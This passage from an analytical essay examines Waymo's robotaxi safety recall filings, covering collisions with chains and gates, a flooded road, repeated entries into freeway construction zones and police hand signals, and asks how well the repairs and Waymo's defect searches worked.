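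The map repair probably involved retrieval, although the filing does not use the word. To add the missing edges, Waymo had to find other poles in drivable space. A program could have found them by comparing the positions of known poles with the road edges on the map, without relying on the faulty damage score. Waymo does not say how many such poles it found, so it is unclear whether the alley was unusual or one of many places where the same collision could have happened.

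### Chains, gates and a claim of earlier knowledge

A chain across a driveway is hard for lidar to detect because it is thin. Suppose a lidar's beams are 0.2 degrees apart vertically. At 30 metres, neighbouring beams are about 10 centimetres apart, so a taut, level chain 2 centimetres thick has only about a one-in-five chance of being hit by a beam. At 10 metres, the chance is nearly three in five, but the car has much less room to stop. A gate is far easier to detect, although the software still has to determine whether it is open, closed or moving.

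NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo on May 13, 2024, partly because of collisions with gates and chains. Ten days later, it sent the company a list of seven such collisions, the earliest from December 4, 2022. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo's internal safety processes had already identified these collisions as an area for improvement, and software updates were in progress when the investigation began.

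Waymo then told NHTSA about nine more collisions between February 28 and December 11, 2024. At least one therefore happened during the period the agency's list covered but was missing from it. Waymo could find more examples of a known failure in its own records, which is a modest success for retrieval, though collisions should be among the easiest events to find.

The company says the software it released on November 7, 2024 "significantly reduced the likelihood" of these collisions. It gives no rate, but the dates allow a rough check. Nine collisions in 287 days is about one a month. At that pace, Waymo's cars would have had about four more between December 26, when the whole fleet had the new software, and May 1, 2025, when the company decided to file the safety recall. The filing lists none. If the software had made no difference, the chance of having none would be about 2%. This would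 be good evidence that the repair worked if Waymo had committed to listing every collision up to May, but the filing contains no such commitment.

It also leaves open whether perception was at fault. Waymo attributes the collisions to how the software detected or responded to the barriers, without saying how many belong in each group. More pictures of chains might help the software detect them, but would do little to stop a car from trying to drive through a closing gate it has detected.

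### Water that the car detected

On April 20, 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40-mile-per-hour speed limit. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) reports that this happened in San Antonio during extreme weather. The car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove into it.

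*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as slowing without stopping after detecting "potentially untraversable" water on faster roads. This is a failure of the driving decision, though perception may have contributed, because the quoted phrase suggests that the software could not reliably estimate the water's depth. A cautious driving system would have stopped given that uncertainty.

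Waymo restricted its service the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood. This reduced the danger quickly without changing how the software responds to a flood. It also makes a later fix harder to check on the road, because the cars will rarely encounter floods.

### Freeway construction, in spring and again in autumn

The construction-zone filing is more useful for judging repairs because the failure recurred. On April 11, 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs announcing a ramp closure and into a planned construction zone on a freeway. Five similar events followed on April 19. Waymo's Field Safety Committee started reviewing them the next day and restricted freeway driving until the company had introduced "operational mitigations".

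Then, on May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes closed for construction. The next day, the committee restricted freeway driving again, this time until it could identify the causes. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), as amended on July 2, says that the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The first is a bad decision and the second a perception failure. The filing says that the cars in the Phoenix events did not recognise the closure signs.

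Waymo does not explain the April mitigations in detail. If they mainly warned the cars about planned closures, they could have kept cars off a closed ramp without improving how the software recognised signs or cones. That would help explain why cars in another region failed a month later. It is also unclear from the filing whether the seven Bay Area cars entered the same closure. If they did, all seven failures came from one difficult scene, much as the two earlier collisions involved the same pickup.

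The filing also doesn't say who noticed the cars. The Washington Times (2026) quotes a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars who said it "started freaking out" as the lanes merged, so people outside the company noticed in at least one case. But the committee met within a day and had a count of seven cars, so Waymo could at least gather similar events quickly once it knew about the problem.

In the June 17 version of the report, Waymo promised only software improvements and new operating procedures. By July, it could explain that the new software recognised construction zones better, gave them more priority over other hazards and slowed the car if it might already be inside one. Waymo also expanded the help remote workers could give. It started installing the software on June 16, resumed some freeway driving on June 25 and finished the installation on June 29.

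The cars were entering closed lanes again by autumn. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, cites another safety recall filing that lists eight incidents between October 1 and November 6. Waymo updated its software on November 6 to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but three more cars entered coned-off lanes on November 9. The next day, according to Rivers, a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were using a rolling roadblock to slow traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

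California then banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, saying they had repeatedly driven into active construction zones. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the company suspended freeway driving nationwide on November 18. It filed the safety recall the next day, without a final remedy.

Cars still entered closed lanes in the autumn, after the June software update. Whether the update made this less common is unknown, because nobody has published how many closures the cars passed correctly before or after it. Waymo attributes the later incidents to "unusual circumstances", so the update may have fixed the more ordinary cases. A useful test of the repairs would run the June and November software on recordings of all 24 incidents listed in the two filings and of many closures that the cars had handled correctly.

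### An officer hidden from view

Waymo filed another safety recall on the same day, covering intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), this recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer.

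界面新闻's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026) summarises the NHTSA notice. The car may stop for an officer's signal but then fail to stay stopped. The recall covers cars with software that predates a September 17 update, and Waymo finished installing the fix on November 6.

While the officer was hidden, the car needed to retain the last instruction and wait for a new one. Tesla's software had a similar problem when a snow cloud hid the vehicle ahead, but it had to retain that vehicle's position rather than a command. Waymo's fault therefore probably lies in how the software used earlier observations, although the available descriptions do not show whether it lost its record of the officer or retained the command and stopped obeying it.

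### What the filings blame

The table shows the delay from the first listed event to the first dated action for the fleet, counting restrictions on where the cars could drive as actions.

| What the cars met | What first revealed it | Days to the first measure | What Waymo's account blames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickup towed backwards | Two collisions | 9 | Prediction |
| Utility pole | A collision | 8 for software; map work began the same day | Perception and the map |
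| Chains and gates | Internal safety processes, according to Waymo; the first listed collision was in December 2022 | 704 to the November 2024 release; earlier updates have no dates | Perception or decision |
| Flooded road | A car drove into the water | 0 | Decision |
| Construction zones in Phoenix | A car entered a closed zone | At least 9 | Perception |
| Construction zones in the Bay Area | Seven cars entered closed lanes | 1 | Perception, decision or both |
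| Closed freeway lanes, autumn 2026 | Cars entered closed lanes | 36 | Recognition and avoidance, in the wording that Wilkins quotes |
| Police hand signals | A collision | Not stated | Failure to stay stopped |

Wilkins attributes the phrase about closed lanes to California's Department of Motor Vehicles but links it to the NHTSA filing, so the wording may be Waymo's own.

According to Waymo, the pickup and flooded road cases were not perception failures. The hidden officer case probably wasn't one either. The pole case was a perception failure, and a faulty map contributed to it. The chain and construction zone cases involved a mixture of perception failures and other problems, but the filings give no breakdown. Counting all these recalls as perception failures would overstate how often Waymo's cars fail to recognise what is in front of them.

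The delays also cover different kinds of work. Waymo could restrict driving near floods within hours because it only had to change where the cars went. A software repair takes longer to build and test, so the nine-day repair for the pickup was faster engineering than the same-day response to the flood.

### Why a successful search leaves no filing

Apart from Waymo's claim about chains and gates, every discovery in the table starts with a car hitting something or driving where it shouldn't. This pattern may seem to show that companies find dangerous failures by accident and that their searches of fleet data contribute little.

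The filings can't support that conclusion because they leave out failures that engineers find and fix before release. Suppose one company's software has 800 weaknesses that could each lead to a safety recall, and its searches find 792 of them in time. The other eight cause incidents and lead to eight filings. A second company's software has 16 such weaknesses and its searches find eight, so it also has eight filings that begin with incidents. The two sets of filings would look the same, even though the first company's searches found 99% of its weaknesses and the second company's found half.

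Part 573 applies to safety defects however a company finds them, even if they haven't caused a collision. If a search revealed a serious defect in software already on the road, Waymo should therefore submit a filing whose chronology begins with that search. None of its filings clearly begins this way. Perhaps Waymo's searches rarely find such defects after release, or perhaps Waymo corrects them in routine updates without classifying them as safety defects.

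The second explanation is plausible, given how Waymo handled the two collisions with the pickup. It had already installed a fix, yet it decided to file a recall only after repeated discussions with NHTSA. It would have been even less likely to file one for a weakness that engineers found in a log and that had never caused a collision.

The filings establish that Waymo's earlier checks did not prevent these failures. By 2024, the company had years of searchable logs, simulation and its own test drivers, but one of its cars still drove into a utility pole. Scooters and dinosaur costumes are better for demonstrating a search engine, but a wooden pole is an ordinary object, and this one became dangerous because it had a low score and a line was missing from the map. An engineer searching for poles could have found thousands that the cars avoided without difficulty.

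Repeated failures reveal more than isolated ones. Waymo knew its cars could enter construction zones once the first one did so in April 2026, or at the latest when the committee met nine days later, so ignorance of the problem can't explain the 18 entries in May and in the autumn. Either the company had not collected a wide enough range of closures, its repair did not work on the ones it had, or its tests missed the remaining problem. The published record contains no later collision like the one with the pickup, but the scene is so rare that this would probably be true even if the repair had failed.

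The collisions with chains and gates fall somewhere in between. Waymo says it knew about the problem before NHTSA investigated, and the collisions continued for at least another seven months. If so, the delay was in fixing the problem; if not, NHTSA may have pointed out a pattern that Waymo had missed in its own records.

An outsider would need a dated internal record to tell which is right. The date is especially important because Waymo says in the filing that its processes had identified "collisions with chains", not that they had found the weakness before a car hit one. A record from before December 4, 2022, the date of the first listed collision, would suggest that Waymo learned of the problem from a test, a near miss or an earlier crash. A record from between that date and May 13, 2024, when the investigation opened, would show that Waymo already knew of the problem, though possibly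 only from its own crash reports.

The record would also have to show what prompted it and which software releases before November 2024 included changes for chains or gates. To check the repair, an outsider would need results for the old and new software on the same set of barriers, and the number of barriers the cars encountered on the road. The last listed collision happened on December 11, 2024, while Waymo was still installing the new release, and the filing does not identify the version that car was running.
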